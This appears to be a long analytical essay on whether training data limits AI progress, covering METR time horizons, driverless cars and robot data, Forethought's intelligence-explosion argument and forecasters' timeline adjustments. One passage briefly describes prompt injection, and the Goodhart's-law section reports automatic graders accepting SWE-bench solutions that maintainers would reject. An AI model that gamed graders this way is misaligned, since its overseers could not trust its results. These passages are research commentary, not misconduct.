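The evidence that RL improves abilities beyond its training tasks is encouraging but indirect. OpenAI's gains over 18 months on one base model suggest that training on a large mixture of tasks has broad benefits, while builders report that training on mathematics transfers less well. Interviewees told Barber and Denain that they arrange tasks to encourage transfer. One wanted tasks that draw on common skills, and another suggested mixing tasks with pass rates of 0%, 5% and 30%, because training on the others makes some of the 0% tasks learnable. If mixing also works for tasks of different lengths, a model could progress from hour-long to day-long tasks without starting from a pass rate near zero.

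METR's time horizon is the best public record of progress on longer tasks. Here it means the time skilled humans need for software tasks that a model completes with a 50% success rate. In METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026), it rises from 3.5 minutes for GPT-4 to 320 minutes for Claude Opus 4.5, although a later correction lowered recent values by up to 20%. In spring 2026 METR estimated the time horizon of an early version of Claude Mythos Preview at 16 hours or more, which is over 250 times that of GPT-4 about three years earlier.

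This growth rules out the view that current methods work only on short tasks. It is weaker evidence that models learned to do long tasks by training on short ones. Effective compute growing 10.7-fold a year would have risen about 1,200-fold over the same three years, enough for a 250-fold longer horizon under Cotra's formula. Training attempts were also getting long. A typical attempt in 2025 had 100,000 tokens, which would take a person about nine hours to read. Developers rarely disclose how long their training tasks are, so outsiders cannot tell how far beyond those lengths the models' abilities extend.

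METR's suite also contains few very long tasks, so METR considers measurements above 16 hours unreliable. The trend therefore gives little information about work that takes weeks. The AI Futures Project nevertheless expects each doubling of the horizon to become easier. It argues that AI systems will eventually outperform people at tasks of every length, so the measured horizon must at some point rise without limit. That would follow if two-week tasks require few skills that one-week tasks do not. The group also lists data among the inputs whose growth may slow and bend the trend downwards.

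Redwood Research's 2026 forecast *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks* predicts that by the end of that year AI systems will succeed half the time at software tasks that would take a person years or even decades. The prediction covers only tasks that are easy and cheap to verify and need few new ideas. A model can run tests every few minutes in such work, so it gets many short signals during a very long job. If the forecast is right, length alone does not prevent models from completing a task. Much shorter tasks could remain hard if they give no reliable sign of progress until the end, and the gap Naam describes between benchmarks and real work is consistent with that.

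The argument for a long delay therefore depends on models having to learn long tasks from long attempts. The 1,440-fold figure and the fraction of a bit per attempt are calculated correctly, but they apply only to practice that cannot be shortened. The share of practice that cannot be shortened looks small for software with good tests, but nobody has measured it for management, strategy or much of research. A developer could measure it by training one copy of a model only on tasks of under an hour and another, with the same compute, on tasks of every length, then comparing the two on projects that take weeks.

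## Driverless cars and robots as evidence on data from the physical world

A model can practise in a thousand copies of a coding environment at once, but a car or a robot arm has to practise in real time, and its mistakes can break things or hurt people. Driverless cars are the best case for studying how much this slows learning, because well-funded companies have worked on them for about two decades and many people predicted when they would arrive.

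### Forecasts and deployment

Marcus recalls in *Face It, Self-Driving Cars Still Haven’t Earned Their Stripes* that a 2016 New York Times article opened with the words "Autonomous cars have arrived". The roboticist Rodney Brooks, who has reviewed his own dated predictions every year since 2018, writes in *Predictions Scorecard, 2022 January 01* (Brooks 2022) that by the start of 2018 people feared truck-driving jobs were about to disappear. In April 2019 Elon Musk told investors that in 2020 Tesla would have a million cars on the road that could drive reliably enough that nobody needed to pay attention. Brooks was already reporting in *AGI Has Been Delayed* that such promises were slipping.

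A fatal crash in 2018 slowed work on driverless cars. Crooked Timber's *Driving across the uncanny valley* (2020) blames the crash on a distracted safety driver. By February 2020 Waymo, owned by Google's parent company, said it was running taxis with nobody at the wheel in the suburbs of Phoenix. These were Level 4 cars, which drive themselves only under limited conditions, in this case on flat roads in sunny weather. Musk had promised something closer to Level 5, a car that can drive itself anywhere.

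In August 2023 regulators approved all-day paid robotaxi service in San Francisco. Interconnects' *Cruise's collisions and adapting to AI* describes how, days later, a taxi from Cruise, a General Motors company, collided with an emergency vehicle. Authorities then ordered Cruise's cars off the streets, and General Motors gave up on the service in December 2024. The Los Angeles Times' *Excited about AI and self-driving cars?* (2024) lists traffic jams, interference with emergency crews and injuries to bystanders among the concerns about robotaxis.

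On 2 September 2026, Waymo opened in Denver, San Diego and Tampa, which brought its total to 14 cities (Compton, 2026, *Waymo expands driverless robotaxi service to 3 major US cities*). According to state data, it completed 1.53 million driverless rides in California that month, 50% more than a year earlier (Hubbard, 2026, *Waymo’s California Rides Hit A Record, But Empty Miles Are Piling Up*). Waymo (2026) reported in February that its system had driven nearly 200 million miles on roads without a human driver and billions in simulation, or at least ten simulated miles for each real one. Ten years after the New York Times announcement, driverless taxis operate commercially in some cities, but no company sells a car that can drive itself everywhere.

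### What caused the delay

Marcus blames edge cases, unusual situations that a learning system has rarely or never encountered. If a hazard comes up once in a million miles, a company has to drive 100 million miles on average to record 100 examples of it, or a billion miles if the hazard is ten times rarer. Some edge cases look trivial to a person. For example, Semafor reports that Waymo recalled more than 1,200 vehicles in May 2025 after repeated collisions with chains, gates and similar barriers.

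Proving that a car is safe also takes a great deal of driving. Suppose human drivers have one fatal crash every 100 million miles, which is roughly the American rate. If a driverless car were exactly as dangerous, its chance of getting through m miles without a fatal crash would be

P(no fatal crash) = e^(−m / 100 million)

Cars no safer than human drivers would have an 11% chance of covering 220 million miles without a fatal crash, and a 5% chance of covering 300 million. Less severe crashes are more common, so a company can show an improvement in those sooner. Noema's *Why We Demand Perfect Machines Yet Tolerate Human Carnage* reports that over more than 220 million miles, Waymo's cars were in 94% fewer crashes with serious injuries than human drivers. However, changing the software weakens the earlier evidence, because the new version may fail in new ways.

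Regulation accounts for some of the delay. California approved Waymo's expansion to 18 counties only in August 2026. Waymo also held itself back, for instance by stopping freeway rides for more than two months that summer. Semafor attributes the slow rollout largely to Google's caution, and cites a 2017 RAND report which found that releasing cars slightly better than human drivers, rather than waiting for much better ones, could save hundreds of thousands of lives over 30 years. Part of the delay therefore came from how much risk companies and the public would accept, and more data would not necessarily have removed it.

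Cost is harder to judge from outside. Hubbard found that 47.9% of Waymo's California miles in the third quarter of 2026 had no rider aboard, and that remote staff helped a car about 4.9 times per 1,000 miles. In *Predictions Scorecard, 2026*, Brooks expects the rate of human intervention to be the key measure of success. Even at Waymo's rate, the labour may be small. If each request takes five minutes and the cars average 20 miles an hour, remote staff work less than one hour for every hundred hours of driving. The empty miles probably cost more than the remote help.

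The four obstacles overlap, so no simple calculation can divide the delay among them. Rare events and the difficulty of proving safety probably explain most of the wait before the first driverless rides, while regulation and cost have more effect on how quickly a working service spreads. A forecaster who treats the whole delay as time spent gathering training data would overestimate how much data matters.

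### Why safety slows learning

AlphaZero taught itself chess by repeatedly playing against itself and learning from the games, and within hours it was better than any human. Narayanan and Kapoor (2025) point out in *AI as Normal Technology* that driverless cars improved through a similar loop. Better software let the cars drive in more realistic conditions, which produced better data, which improved the software. This loop took over two decades because safety limited how much a company could scale up from one round to the next.

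A made-up example shows how strong this limit can be. A company that has driven 10,000 miles and needs 100 million must increase its driving 10,000-fold. If each round of driving takes a year and the company is willing only to triple its mileage each round, it needs a little over eight years, compared with four if it can increase its mileage tenfold each round. AlphaZero had no such limit, since it could lose millions of games without hurting anybody.

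In *Does AI Progress Have a Speed Limit?*, Cotra and Narayanan distinguish slow data collection from harmful mistakes, two causes that the car example combines. Narayanan says AI research tools work better than AI shopping agents partly because a bad paragraph does less harm than a bad purchase. He says AI systems that transfer skills from games to open-ended tasks would count against his view, as would truly convincing simulations.

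Driverless cars are usually compared with a teenager, who needs about 20 hours of practice to learn to drive, according to Transformer's *A data bottleneck could slow the superintelligence race*. At 20 miles an hour, Waymo's 220 million miles come to 11 million hours, or 550,000 times as much. That ratio is a misleading measure of how much practice the system needed, because Waymo's cars drove those miles after they could already drive themselves. The teenager also starts with tens of thousands of waking hours of watching how objects and people move.

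Still, the teenager shows that a learner who understands the world needs little practice to learn to drive. In a reply to Second Thoughts' *Lab vs. Life*, a reader therefore argues that driverless cars came late because the technology wasn't good enough, and that human-level AI would learn most jobs as fast as people do. If so, the record of driverless cars mainly reflects the poor sample efficiency of the systems companies had. But efficient learning would not reduce the 300 million miles in the safety calculation. People accept a new driver after a short test because they have long experience with human drivers, and they would have no such experience with a new AI system.

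### The gap in robot data

Robots that handle objects have far less data to learn from. Ken Goldberg, a roboticist at the University of California, Berkeley, estimates that a person would need about 100,000 years to read and view the text and images used to train a large vision-language model (Goldberg (2025), in *Closing the 100,000 Year “Data Gap” in Robotics*). At Cotra's rate of about 100 million tokens per year of reading, 100,000 years of text alone is about 10 trillion tokens, close to the size of the largest disclosed text datasets of 2024.

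Robot training data needs video matched with the robot's movements. One way to get it is teleoperation, in which a person steers the robot through a task, such as folding a towel, while a computer records the camera footage and the position of every joint. The largest such dataset Goldberg knew of held about one year of experience, which many people and robots had collected in under a year. At that rate, he notes, collecting as much robot data as there is language data would take 100,000 years.

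That date assumes that collection never speeds up and that robots need as much data as language models. The table varies both assumptions, starting from one year of data collected in the first year.

| Yearly growth in collection | Time to reach 100,000 years of data | Time to reach 1,000 years of data |
|---|---|---|
| None | 100,000 years | 1,000 years |
| Twofold | 17 years | 10 years |
| Threefold | 11 years | 7 years |
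| Tenfold | 6 years | 4 years |

Cost would not rule out even the larger amount. A hundred thousand years is about 877 million hours, which at an assumed $20 an hour comes to $17.5 billion in wages, plus the cost of the robots. Getting enough variety is harder, because operators who spent all those hours folding towels would teach a robot very little about repairing a sink.

Working robots can collect data while they earn money. Goldberg co-founded Ambi Robotics, whose machines sort packages, and he reports that they gathered 22 years of data in four years while handling over 100 million packages, or around 520 packages per hour of data. The machines drop a package a few times an hour, so they succeed more than 99% of the time. The company then used what it had learned from sorting to build machines that stack packages. Goldberg recommends that robot developers in general start with one narrow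 job, combine learned models with conventional engineering, and then move on to neighbouring skills. His company sells robots built this way, so he has a stake in the advice. The method also works best when the job hardly changes, but a general-purpose robot needs data from jobs that vary a lot.

### Video, simulation and learned world models

Internet video shows people cooking, folding laundry and using tools. Goldberg puts YouTube at about 35,000 years of video. That looks too low, because the upload rate Villalobos and colleagues used in their estimate of video data implies that nearly that much is added every year. Whatever the total, the main obstacle is that flat video doesn't record a hand's exact position in three dimensions or how hard it grips. Goldberg does not expect researchers to recover precise finger movements from video in the foreseeable future.

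Simulation already works well for robots that walk, fly or do backflips. It is much less reliable for handling objects, because the result depends on tiny changes in contact, shape and friction that are hard to measure. An error of less than a millimetre can make a robot drop a glass of water. Robots can therefore succeed in a simulation and fail with the real object, which roboticists call the sim-to-real gap. In Goldberg and Euchner (2026), *Robotics, Art, and the 100,000-Year Data Gap*, Goldberg names friction and touch as reasons robots lag behind chatbots. Musk and Nvidia's Jensen Huang are far more optimistic. According to The Robot Report, they expect humanoid robots to perform surgery or replace factory workers within a few years.

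A newer approach is to learn the simulator from data. The Waymo World Model, announced in February 2026, can start from a real event on the road and generate camera and laser-sensor images of how it might have continued, for instance with a car coming the wrong way. A Waymo spokeswoman told Transport Topics that traditional simulators are limited by the data companies collect on the road. According to The Decoder's *Waymo taps Google Deepmind Genie 3 to simulate driving scenarios*, the model is based on Genie 3, a general model from Google DeepMind trained on a huge and varied set of videos, and Waymo says this lets it simulate situations its cars have never met.

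If the simulations are accurate enough, they are the kind of evidence that Narayanan said would count against his speed limit. A developer could generate a once-in-a-million-miles hazard as often as it liked, which would directly address the problem of rare events. A good test would be to train one version of the driving software with the generated events and one without, then compare them on real hazards. Success would not necessarily carry over to robot hands, which work through contact, the part that simulators get wrong. A car mostly has to avoid touching things, so realistic images and movements can be enough to simulate its driving.

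### Whether cars are a good comparison

Driving is an extreme case because mistakes can kill people. IEEE Spectrum's *What Self-Driving Cars Tell Us About AI Risks* counts at least 25 confirmed deaths linked to automotive AI in the United States since 2016. A warehouse robot that drops a parcel does much less harm, so a company can deploy it at a success rate that would be unacceptable on a road. Deployment could therefore grow faster in many physical jobs than it did for cars. Nursing, surgery and work around children are closer to driving, because mistakes there can seriously hurt people.

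Most of the history of driverless cars also came before large pretrained models. Waymo's *Demonstrably Safe AI For Autonomous Driving* (2025) describes a system built around a foundation model, a large model that supports many functions. The company's recent expansion could be due to general models shortening the work of entering a new city, but it could equally be due to more money and years of accumulated driving data, so it doesn't show how much pretraining helped. The newer system still has the old difficulties, as the freeway pause and the steady rate of remote help show.

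The comparison with cars matters most for forecasts of AI that can do all human work, because much of that work is physical. It is almost irrelevant to the Automated Coder, which works with files and tests, can undo most of its mistakes and needs no data on friction. Office jobs are in between. Narayanan and Kapoor expect the same limit in customer service and travel booking, where an AI system has to learn from real customers, but errors there do less harm than on the road and a company can run many conversations at once. A forecaster can, without contradiction, give an early date for automated software engineering and a much later one for automated plumbing, unless a learning method developed on digital tasks works just as well on physical ones.

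## Whether data would slow research done by AI

In some of the fastest forecasts of human-level AI, AI systems take over AI research, discover how to learn new skills from little data, and then take on the rest of the economy's work. These forecasts depend on a learning method that works equally well on digital and physical tasks. Forethought's *Data bottlenecks won't prevent an intelligence explosion*, published on 8 September 2026, makes the most detailed case that a shortage of data would not stop this process. It divides the process into three phases and reaches a different conclusion about each. Tom Davidson, a senior research fellow at Forethought, also argued in Transformer that a shortage of data would not stop the process.

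| Phase | What happens | Verdict on data |
|---|---|---|
| Automating AI research | Scaling continues until AI matches human AI researchers | May cause a significant delay |
| Software intelligence explosion | AI systems improve AI software ever faster without much growth in compute | Slows progress, probably by less than a factor of 2, without stopping acceleration |
| Learning other work | AI learns thousands of jobs from data about each one | In competitive industries, AI learns to automate most work within about a year |

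### Reaching AI that matches human researchers

Forethought ends the first phase when an AI company would make about as much research progress using only its AI systems as using only its human researchers. This is more demanding than the Automated Coder milestone because it covers all of AI research. Progress would already be speeding up by then, since people and AI systems together would achieve more than either alone. As a rough illustration, suppose they do ten times as much thinking together as the researchers did alone, and progress depends equally on thinking and on compute for experiments. Software progress would then be about 10^0.5, or 3.2, times as fast.

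Data could delay this phase significantly, as Forethought concedes. Models have plenty of code to learn from, but few records show research taste, the ability to judge which experiments are worth running. If skills learned through RL keep transferring poorly, developers may have to build tasks for most parts of AI research, or record researchers' screens as they work. The article does not examine this phase closely or estimate the delay's length. But this phase matters most for a timeline, because a delay here pushes back everything after it. By contrast, if the explosion itself would otherwise take a year, doubling its length adds only one more year.

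Tom Reed, a former researcher at GovAI, a research centre on AI governance, expects data to slow this phase in particular. He told Transformer that AI research involves many skills that people learn only by doing it, such as designing experiments and running huge compute clusters. Much of this knowledge is tacit, meaning that people use it without writing it down, and some depends on studies that nobody has run. Reed imagines every employee of the chipmaker TSMC wearing a camera and narrating their work. In his scenario, collecting the recordings would take months, the first attempt to train on them would fail, and developers would need more time to learn how to use them. He thinks such delays would add up to several years.

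Chipmaking is an awkward example, because a software intelligence explosion by definition uses roughly the compute already available. Data for software research should be easier to get than most, because developers can record their own staff and see exactly where their AI systems fail. Reed (2026), in *The Goodhart Singularity*, also makes an exception for coding, where an AI company is its own customer.

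Peter McIntyre runs Trajectory Labs, which builds RL environments for several leading AI companies, and he reports a shortage of specialists. Some of the company's tasks train models to resist prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in text that the model reads. Designing these tasks takes experts in attacking AI systems, and McIntyre told Transformer that there are "only so many top red teamers in the world that you can hire". Like other suppliers, he has a stake in the claim, but it is useful evidence about the first phase, when people design most of the tasks. It is weaker evidence about the later phases, because AI systems might by then design the attacks themselves.

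### New techniques and better-than-expert data

Forethought does not expect the quantity of data to limit an intelligence explosion. Better software can reach the same ability with less compute and data, and researchers can reuse one dataset in thousands of experiments. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion? (2026)*, a paper for policymakers, is less confident and warns that limited growth in compute or data could slow software progress. Forethought does accept that there is one problem with the coverage of data and one with its quality.

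The coverage problem arises when AI systems make discoveries. Current models understand the Transformer mainly from millions of tutorials, forum answers and programs that use it. If an AI system invents something equally important, no such material will exist at first. AI that matched human researchers on the old techniques could fall behind them on the new ones. Forethought calls this disadvantage the "paradigm tax".

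Adding a description of the invention to the next model's training data would help only a little, because AI still has low sample efficiency. Forethought estimates that language models learn from 100,000 to a million times more tokens than a person processes in a lifetime. Developers could use compute to have AI systems write the missing tutorials and practice problems, or they could avoid unfamiliar techniques and lose the benefit, but either choice would slow progress. AI could eventually gain an advantage, because humans also have no experience with a new technique, and thousands of copies of an AI system could practise it at once.

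The quality problem begins when models need better examples than human experts can give. Until then, developers can get better data by paying people to demonstrate their skills. OpenAI reportedly paid more than 100 former investment bankers around $150 an hour to build financial models. Once models reach the level of the best experts, which Forethought calls the human-quality ceiling, developers have to construct better data. They can have an AI system think about a problem for a long time, then train the next model to reach the same answer quickly. Experts can also set tasks they could not solve themselves, as long as they can check the answers.

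Data can therefore keep improving past the ceiling, but each improvement takes more work than copying an expert did. In many subjects, training data has been nearing this ceiling for some time. Forethought adds that the effect is probably small if software progress in those subjects has not slowed.

### Whether the slowdown stays the same size

Forethought argues that both problems would cause a one-time slowdown but would not stop progress from accelerating. Suppose that AI would otherwise take 4 months to go from human level to somewhat superhuman, and 1 more month to reach superintelligence. If data problems make every step take 1.5 times as long, the steps take 6 months and 1.5 months. The total rises from 5 months to 7.5, but the second step still takes a quarter as long as the first.

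This conclusion depends on the factor of 1.5 staying constant. Let r be the length of each step divided by the length of the previous one when there are no data problems, so r = 1/4 here. Let g be the amount by which the data factor is multiplied at each step. Then

length of next step ÷ length of current step = g × r

and progress accelerates only if g × r is below 1. Each row of the table starts with a 4-month step that data problems stretch to 6 months.

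| r | g | Lengths of four successive steps (months) |
|---|---|---|
| 1/4 | 1 | 6, 1.5, 0.4, 0.1 |
| 1/4 | 2 | 6, 3, 1.5, 0.75 |
| 1/4 | 4 | 6, 6, 6, 6 |
| 0.8 | 1 | 6, 4.8, 3.8, 3.1 |
| 0.8 | 1.25 | 6, 6, 6, 6 |
| 0.8 | 1.5 | 6, 7.2, 8.6, 10.4 |

With r at 1/4, progress would still accelerate even if the data factor doubled at every step. With a weaker feedback loop, where each step would otherwise take 80% as long as the last, the data factor would only have to grow by 25% per step to stop the acceleration.

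Forethought expects a constant factor because once AI passes the ceiling, no later step can draw on a stock of better human data. Every step would then face the same obstacle, but the obstacle could still change in size. New techniques often build on one another, so a model learning the fifth technique invented by AI may also need training material for the previous four.

Data might also fail to keep up with other inputs. Suppose data and everything else are complements (ρ = −1) in the formula for scarce inputs introduced earlier. If the two are equal, a 10% gain in progress takes 22% more of everything else. If everything else is already nine times as plentiful as data, it must grow to eleven times its current amount for the same gain. In this case, the factor stays constant only if AI systems produce useful data as fast as they improve everything else.

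A similar effect occurs when AI speeds up only part of the research. Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, consider two necessary processes that use equal amounts of compute. If AI makes one of them need almost no compute, overall efficiency only doubles. For example, AI might quickly improve the code that runs models but make little progress on new model designs, which take much more compute to check. Progress would speed up and then stall until AI also became good at designing models.

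The factor could also shrink. If AI research raises sample efficiency, each new technique takes fewer examples to learn, and the paradigm tax eventually disappears. Forethought also considers that data quality may have been getting gradually harder to improve as it nears the human ceiling. Past trends would then already include this slowdown, and progress would accelerate more than expected once AI passed the ceiling. Forethought thinks a sudden increase in difficulty at the ceiling is more likely.

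One reader of Forethought's newsletter suggests that acceleration might not start until AI is roughly as sample-efficient as people. Research taste goes out of date as a field changes, and keeping it current requires learning from few examples. If that is right, AI systems would have to solve much of the data problem, with a lot of human help, before the explosion.

A fixed wait for data, by contrast, would limit how fast an intelligence explosion could go without necessarily preventing one. If every round of training has to wait a month for data from outside the company, no round can take less than a month. Ord (2026), in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, shows that a minimum time per round rules out the growth towards infinity by a finite date that some models of an intelligence explosion predict. Growth can still be faster than exponential if the gains per round increase quickly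 enough. For instance, an ability score that squares itself every month goes from 2 to 4, 16 and 256 in three months.

### What would measure the effect

Nobody has measured g. The available estimates mostly concern r, or whether AI research would accelerate at all without growth in compute and staff. Cunningham and colleagues calculate that it would accelerate if one extra point on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks, raised the productivity of AI research by at least 15%. Their rough estimate for the period since coding agents appeared is 9%, though they think the figure has been rising. At 9%, progress would slow if compute and staff stopped growing, even without a new data problem.

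*The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments* also estimates that returns to software research are below 1, the threshold at which progress would sustain its pace. The estimate is about a third of what it would be without accounting for the compute that experiments require. The paper proposes experiments to separate the contribution of data from other software gains, which would show how much of the past trend came from improvements that may soon get harder.

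In the model by Cunningham and colleagues, a data shortage prevents acceleration if it weakens a link in the feedback loop as AI improves. A constant handicap does not change the condition for acceleration. This supports Forethought's logic, but the handicap may not be constant. The team cites earlier work which found that most algorithmic progress lets models learn more from the same data, which would help keep g low. However, Interconnects' *State of play of AI progress* observes that each additional task is getting more expensive to solve. This could mean that g is above 1, but harder tasks and larger training runs would also raise costs.

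Measuring how well AI does research would not be enough either. *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement (2026)* points out that existing evaluations do not show how a better AI researcher changes the productivity of later AI development. Researchers could test the paradigm tax directly by training a model on text from before 2017, when the Transformer appeared, and measuring how much machine-written material it needs to master the design. Repeating the test with a later technique that builds on the Transformer would show whether that amount grows.

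To study the quality problem, a developer could measure how much compute it takes to produce data that raises ability by a fixed amount, in subjects where models are below, near and above expert level. If that amount of compute kept rising across model generations, g would probably be above 1. Cunningham and colleagues ask AI companies to publish how they divide research spending between people, data, experiments and running AI systems. Transformer reports guesses that generating data takes around 20% of compute.

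### Transfer of learning methods

During the intelligence explosion, companies would train AI mainly for AI research and related digital skills. Forethought expects it to learn other work quickly afterwards, because a learning method can transfer even when a trained network does not. A network trained on chess plays Go badly, but AlphaZero mastered both games by using the same learning method to train a separate network for each. Researchers developed the Transformer for text, and it now also works for images, sound and robot control. The poor transfer of trained networks is therefore only weak evidence that a new learning method would not work across many kinds of jobs.

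These examples show that a method can work in a new field, but not that it will learn from little data there. AlphaZero could play unlimited games under known rules, and developers who train robots with Transformers still lack data. Forethought's prediction requires sample efficiency to transfer to new fields, which is harder than getting the same method to work there.

Human learning is the best example of that. It evolved for life on the savanna, and people now use it to study physics or accounting. One objection is that evolution itself was a kind of pretraining that stored billions of years of knowledge in the brain. Patel replies in *The data black hole at the center of AI* that the human genome holds only about 3 gigabytes, while leading models take up terabytes. He thinks evolution mostly found good settings and goals for learning. His reply supports Forethought's view, because it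 suggests that an efficient general learning method exists and can be compact.

Building larger models would not be enough to make AI learn from as little data as people do. Patel estimates that a person hears and reads about 200 million tokens by adulthood, while a leading model trains on tens to hundreds of trillions. He calculates that even an infinitely large model would still need about a tenth as much data to reach the same loss. Small training experiments with repeated text and ensembles improved data efficiency by a factor of 2 to 4. Forethought suggests other approaches, including learning from experience while doing a task, synthetic data and new training methods. Patel leaves open whether AI systems doing research could solve this problem if they learn inefficiently themselves.

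According to Patel, teaching AI a new skill currently takes hundreds of experts to write examples and marking schemes. Data suppliers advertise separately for people to convert old documents into polished Word files and for lawyers to draft securities filings. If AI still learned this way after the explosion, every field would need its own large collection of demonstrations. Learning could be slow but still profitable, because, as Patel notes, a company can spread the cost of very inefficient training over billions of uses, which it can't do with a human employee.

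Choosing a good learning method also requires problems to test it on. Reed doubts that AI researchers in a data centre would have enough varied, real problems to compare methods properly. Forethought responds that they could develop methods on some digital tasks, such as coding and mathematics, and test them on very different ones, such as World of Warcraft and specialist accounting software, along with a few real-world tasks. Success across such different tasks would be encouraging, but most tasks that run on a computer can be restarted quickly and have results a program can record, while much real work lacks both features.

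Reed's title refers to Goodhart's law, the principle that a measure stops being good when people make it their target. Reed cites a finding that software maintainers would have rejected almost half of the SWE-bench solutions that automatic graders accepted. Researchers who used such graders to choose between learning methods might pick the method that was best at satisfying the graders.

Ability at AI research could then accelerate while ability at other work did not, a case that Cunningham and colleagues include in their model. For example, if each 1% improvement in algorithms makes the next improvements come 1.2% faster in absolute terms, the growth rate of algorithmic efficiency rises, because 1.2 is above the threshold of 1. But if each 1% improvement also weakens the benefit that other work gets from better algorithms by 0.3%, the figure for other work is 1.2 − 0.3 = 0.9. This is below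 the threshold, so ability at that work does not accelerate.

### Recording people at work

Even an AI that learns efficiently needs some experience of each job. Forethought estimates that 1,000 people could provide about 300 years of it in four months by recording their screens and wearing head cameras. The exact figure is 333 years of ordinary employment, so an emergency that each worker faces once in ten years would appear about 33 times in the recordings.

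If a person needs three years to learn the job, the recordings contain about 111 times that much experience. That is enough for an AI system that needs 100 times as much practice as a person, but far too little for one that needs 100,000 times as much, the low end of Forethought's estimate for current models. That estimate compares a model's whole training with a person's whole life, so the gap for one additional job may be smaller. The four-month figure is plausible only if AI research has already produced a much better learning method, as Forethought assumes.

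McIntyre told Transformer that raw recordings are probably too unstructured for current training methods. A better method might let models learn from them, as a human apprentice does. But four months of recordings would not contain a complete two-year project, however many people took part.

The recordings would partly address Reed's objection that many kinds of work leave no useful record. The internet has plenty of advice on how to negotiate but few step-by-step records of negotiations, and Reed compares training on that advice to teaching AlphaZero from chess commentary. Better sample efficiency does not help without relevant examples, and cameras would create some. But they could not capture information that does not exist yet, such as how customers respond to a product that no company has offered. Reed argues that AI systems would have to learn such things by working in the economy,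 at the speed at which people react.

### Firms that control the data

Companies might also refuse to share their data, since it could help competitors copy what makes them successful. Forethought notes that businesses currently prefer AI suppliers that promise never to train on their data, but it expects many to change their minds if offered enough. AI trained on data from many firms could create far more value than those firms earn, so a developer could pay them more than their expected future profits, perhaps in its own shares.

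A deal that would benefit everyone can still fail. Forethought gives the example of three companies that supply bread, butter and cheese for sandwiches, each earning $1 a year. If all three sell their data to an AI company, the industry earns $9. If only two sell, it earns $5, but the third company can demand $4 of that because its data is now scarce. The other two are left with $1 between them, half of what they earned before. If all three sell, at least one gets $3 or less and would have earned more by holding out. Forethought is unsure how realistic this example is.

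A developer could instead train a separate AI system for each firm and agree not to use the data anywhere else. This protects the firm's advantage but gives each system much less to learn from. If the 1,000 recorded workers are spread evenly across 50 firms, each system learns from 20 people, or 6.7 years of experience instead of 333. For a job that takes a person three years to learn, exclusive deals would work only if AI were almost as sample-efficient as people, or had already learned the occupation elsewhere and needed only the firm's own procedures.

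Employees may resist training their replacements, and Forethought acknowledges that privacy law could cause real delays in heavily regulated industries. It expects fewer legal problems elsewhere, because companies already share sensitive data with cloud providers. It also argues that firms in competitive industries could not put off adopting AI for long once a rival had done so. Its one-year estimate includes eight months after the recordings for negotiation, training and fixing early failures.

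Reed thinks owners of data have more bargaining power than they realise. An AI company that could not buy the data might enter an industry itself, build factories and hire workers to wear cameras and motion sensors. Reed accepts that this could work, but he expects it to be expensive and to make the speed of AI progress depend on how fast the company can build those businesses.

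## How forecasters adjust for data and for the unknown

Most timeline models have no term for companies that refuse to share their data, or for any other shortage of training material, so a forecaster who takes these problems seriously has to adjust the model's output by judgement. Forecasters call the result an all-things-considered forecast, and readers easily confuse it with the model's output. For instance, Epoch AI's Direct Approach model uses the way performance improves with scale to estimate how much compute transformative AI needs. Its default inputs give a median of 2036 and a 70% chance by 2050. *XPT forecasts on some Direct Approach model inputs* points out that those inputs only extend historical trends, and that the result is not the all-things-considered view of Epoch AI's staff.

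The AI Futures Project publishes both kinds of forecast and its members' reasons for the difference between them. It still had to correct news articles about its dates, in *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027*. In AXRP's *Eli Lifland on AI 2027*, Lifland recalls that journalists had attributed forecasts made with his parameters to Kokotajlo.

### The published adjustments

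In December 2025, Lifland ran the group's model with his own parameters and got a median of late 2030 for the Automated Coder. He then moved the median to mid-2032 and the 90th percentile from 2062 to 2085. His main reasons were unknown limitations and mistakes in the model, and data bottlenecks that it leaves out. He does not say how much of the delay comes from each. He expects data to matter mainly if developers cannot fully rely on synthetic data.

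Kokotajlo's December adjustment exists in two versions. In the LessWrong text of *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model*, he makes every date one year later, moving his median from 2029 to 2030. In the text on the AI Futures Project's blog, he keeps the median at 2029. In both, he widens the tails, giving a 9% chance of "things going crazy" by the end of 2026 and a 6% chance that artificial general intelligence (AGI) still does not exist in 2050. Later statements fit the blog version. In its April update, the AI Futures Project measures his next change from late 2029, and Lifland also gives 2029 in the interview.

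Halstead published his first forecast in the AI Futures Project's August 2026 update, alongside new ones from the other two.

| Forecaster and date | Model's output for the Automated Coder | After adjustment | Main reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lifland, December 2025 | Median late 2030, 90th percentile 2062 | Median mid-2032, 90th percentile 2085 | Unknown mistakes and data |
| Kokotajlo, December 2025 | Median 2029 | Median 2029 or 2030, wider tails | Caution |
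| Lifland, August 2026 | His own parameters | Later than the model | Unknown mistakes and data |
| Kokotajlo, August 2026 | His own parameters | One month earlier, slightly narrower | Agreement between methods, and the record of *AI 2027* |
| Halstead, August 2026 | 70% by January 2030, nearly 90% by January 2035 | 60% and 80% | The model seems too confident |

The three therefore disagree about whether to correct the same model. Kokotajlo made no separate allowance for data, and wrote in August that he knew of no further argument strong enough to move him far from the model's output.

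New evidence can move a forecast as much as these adjustments. Between December and April, Kokotajlo's median moved almost a year and a half earlier, and Lifland's moved by a similar amount. Lifland's total December adjustment for data and unknown mistakes had moved the forecast later by about as much.

For the August forecasts, the group also decided to assume that AI development goes as fast as is technically feasible, without, for example, government intervention to slow it down. Its earlier documents had implied that the forecasts allowed for such delays, but some members had left them out. On a strict reading, the new assumption also excludes data shortages caused by privacy or copyright law. To estimate when the Automated Coder will actually appear, a reader has to add time for these delays.

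### Judging whether an adjustment was right

Lifland supports his allowance for unknown mistakes with one earlier case. The model behind *AI 2027* gave a median of December 2028 for the superhuman coder, a somewhat more demanding milestone than the Automated Coder. He put his own median at 2030 because he suspected the model was missing something, and he now thinks 2030 looks more accurate. If 2030 means mid-2030, his adjustment made the wait, counted from April 2025, about 40% longer. His December 2025 adjustment to the newer model made the wait about a third longer, even though it also covered data. This fits his comment that the newer model needs a smaller allowance because the group has tested it more thoroughly.

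Lifland is comparing his old adjustment with his later beliefs, which come largely from a newer model by the same group. The comparison shows that he was right to expect corrections to the old model, but because nobody has built a superhuman coder yet, it doesn't show that his date was closer to the truth.

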